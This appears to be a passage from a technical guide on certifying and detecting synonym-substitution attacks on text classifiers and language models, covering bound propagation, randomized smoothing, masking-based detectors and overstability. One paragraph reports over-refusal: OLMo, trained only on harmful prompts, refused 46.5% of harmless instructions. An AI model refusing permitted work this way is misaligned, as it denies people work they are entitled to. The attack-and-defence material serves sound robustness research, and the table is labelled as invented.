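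Neural networks need an extra step called interval bound propagation. For each number in a word's embedding, the method finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. It then works out the lowest and highest values that each later number in the network could take. For a sum of inputs x multiplied by weights w, the lower limit is

lowest output = Σ (w × lowest x, where w > 0) + Σ (w × highest x, where w < 0)

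If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. Training minimizes the loss computed from these worst-case scores, which are the lowest for the correct label and the highest for the others.

The ranges also include combinations of numbers that belong to no real word, and this slack tends to grow from layer to layer. The proof can therefore fail even when no adversarial version exists. A search has the opposite weakness, since it can miss one that does exist. For a given list of substitutes,

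certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under a search

Reporting both ends shows how much remains unknown.

The guarantee covers only substitutes on the list, so it doesn't cover paraphrases, or "stellar" if the list omits that word. If the list wrongly includes "fine" as a substitute for "superb", the training pushes the model to ignore a real difference in meaning. Certified training is useful mainly when many words may change at once, since for single-word changes a tester can run the model on every listed substitute.

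Another approach, randomized smoothing, works with any model. *SAFER*, a 2020 method, makes many copies of the input, replaces each word in each copy with a random entry from its synonym list (which includes the word itself), and takes a majority vote of the model's outputs. Suppose each list has ten entries, and the lists for "superb" and "splendid" share nine of them. Swapping one word for the other then changes the probabilities of the random copies by at most a tenth. If 85% of the votes were positive, at least 75% still are, and the label can't flip. With the same overlap for r changed words, the share of positive votes can fall by at most

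1 − 0.9^r

For four words this is 0.34, which leaves a majority of 51%. For five it is 0.41, so the proof fails. The 85% is estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses smoothing for large models because some other certification methods are hard to scale up. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to synonym substitution in large language models, and picks synonyms with WordNet and embeddings to avoid having to ask a model for them. Smoothing still needs many runs for every input, and the guarantee covers the majority vote, not the single answer a user would normally get. Voting is also simple only when the possible answers are few and fixed, as in classification, so certification remains a poor fit for a chatbot's free-form replies.

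### Detecting altered inputs

A developer who can't retrain a model may be able to detect altered inputs and send them to a person. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, detect altered inputs by masking words. They rank the words of an input by gradient size, mask each of the top 20 in turn, and measure how far the embedding of the whole text moves. A small neural network then uses the gradient sizes and these distances to predict whether someone has altered the text. Masking only five words worked almost as well.

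Masking a word moved the embeddings of adversarial texts about 1.9 times as far as those of ordinary texts. The ratio was nearly the same for randomly chosen words, so the instability seems to affect the whole text and not just the altered words. Ranking the words still made the detector more accurate.

Tuck and Verma report detection accuracy above 85% across three datasets, three attacks and two models, but with gradient ranking, only 13 of the 18 combinations reached that level. The other five all involved BERT-Attack, whose substitute words fit their context better than TextFooler's. The lowest accuracy was 75.5%. A detector trained on either BERT-Attack or TextFooler worked fairly well on the other. A detector trained on misspellings had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.943 on misspellings but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

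Half of the test inputs were adversarial, but such inputs would be rare in most real services. If a detector catches 90% of adversarial inputs, wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. A single natural synonym is probably the hardest change to detect, because it leaves the least evidence of tampering. An ordinary user might have chosen the same word, and a detector can't make the model answer that user correctly.

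GPS needs labelled examples of attacks and white-box access to compute its gradients. *RTD-Guard* (2026) is an alternative that needs only black-box access and looks for tokens that seem to be replacements.

### When a model ignores real changes

Training a model to ignore synonyms can also teach it to ignore word changes that alter the meaning. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) cites two earlier studies, by Tramèr and colleagues and by Chen, Ji and Evans, which found that standard adversarial training may make models more prone to this fault, called overstability.

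The design of SP-Defense creates this risk. Its special words for positive reviews are much more common in negative ones, and could include "dreadful". It might therefore train a classifier to label "The plot is thin but the cast is dreadful" as positive. The ρ of 99.8% on training reviews is close enough to 100% to suggest overstability there. Clean accuracy barely changed, but it may not reveal the problem because most reviews contain more than one clue to their sentiment.

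Wolf and colleagues observed a similar effect. After they trained OLMo only on prompts it should refuse, it refused 46.5% of harmless instructions, up from 3.0% before training. The model would have scored well on a test that included only prompts it should refuse.

To test for the fault, give each test input two altered versions, one with a synonym and one with a word that changes the correct answer. The model handles the pair correctly only if it keeps its answer for the synonym and changes it for the other word. Invented results might look like this:

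| | Right after the synonym | Right after the real change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 64% |
| After training | 92% | 60% | 55% |

Judged by synonyms alone, the training was a success, but the model now handles fewer pairs correctly.

Antonyms, added negations and changed numbers are good ways to change a prompt's meaning, but people need to confirm the new answers. In an example from the 2023 paper, replacing "great" with "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't affect whether the sentence implies that "we should have some outdoor activities". The paper's method, GradObstinate, uses gradients to search the whole vocabulary for words that leave the output unchanged. It finds cases that a list of antonyms would miss, but some are hard to judge. In one, "The women are doing yoga" becomes "The women are doing burg", and it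 isn't clear what a model should output.

The same pairs can also be used in training. Chen, Ji and Evans proposed a balanced form of adversarial training that addresses both faults. It uses contrastive learning, which generally pulls the representations of matching texts together and pushes those of different texts apart. As with synonyms, a developer who does this should keep some antonyms out of training for testing, because a model may learn that "dreadful" reverses a review and still miss "dire".
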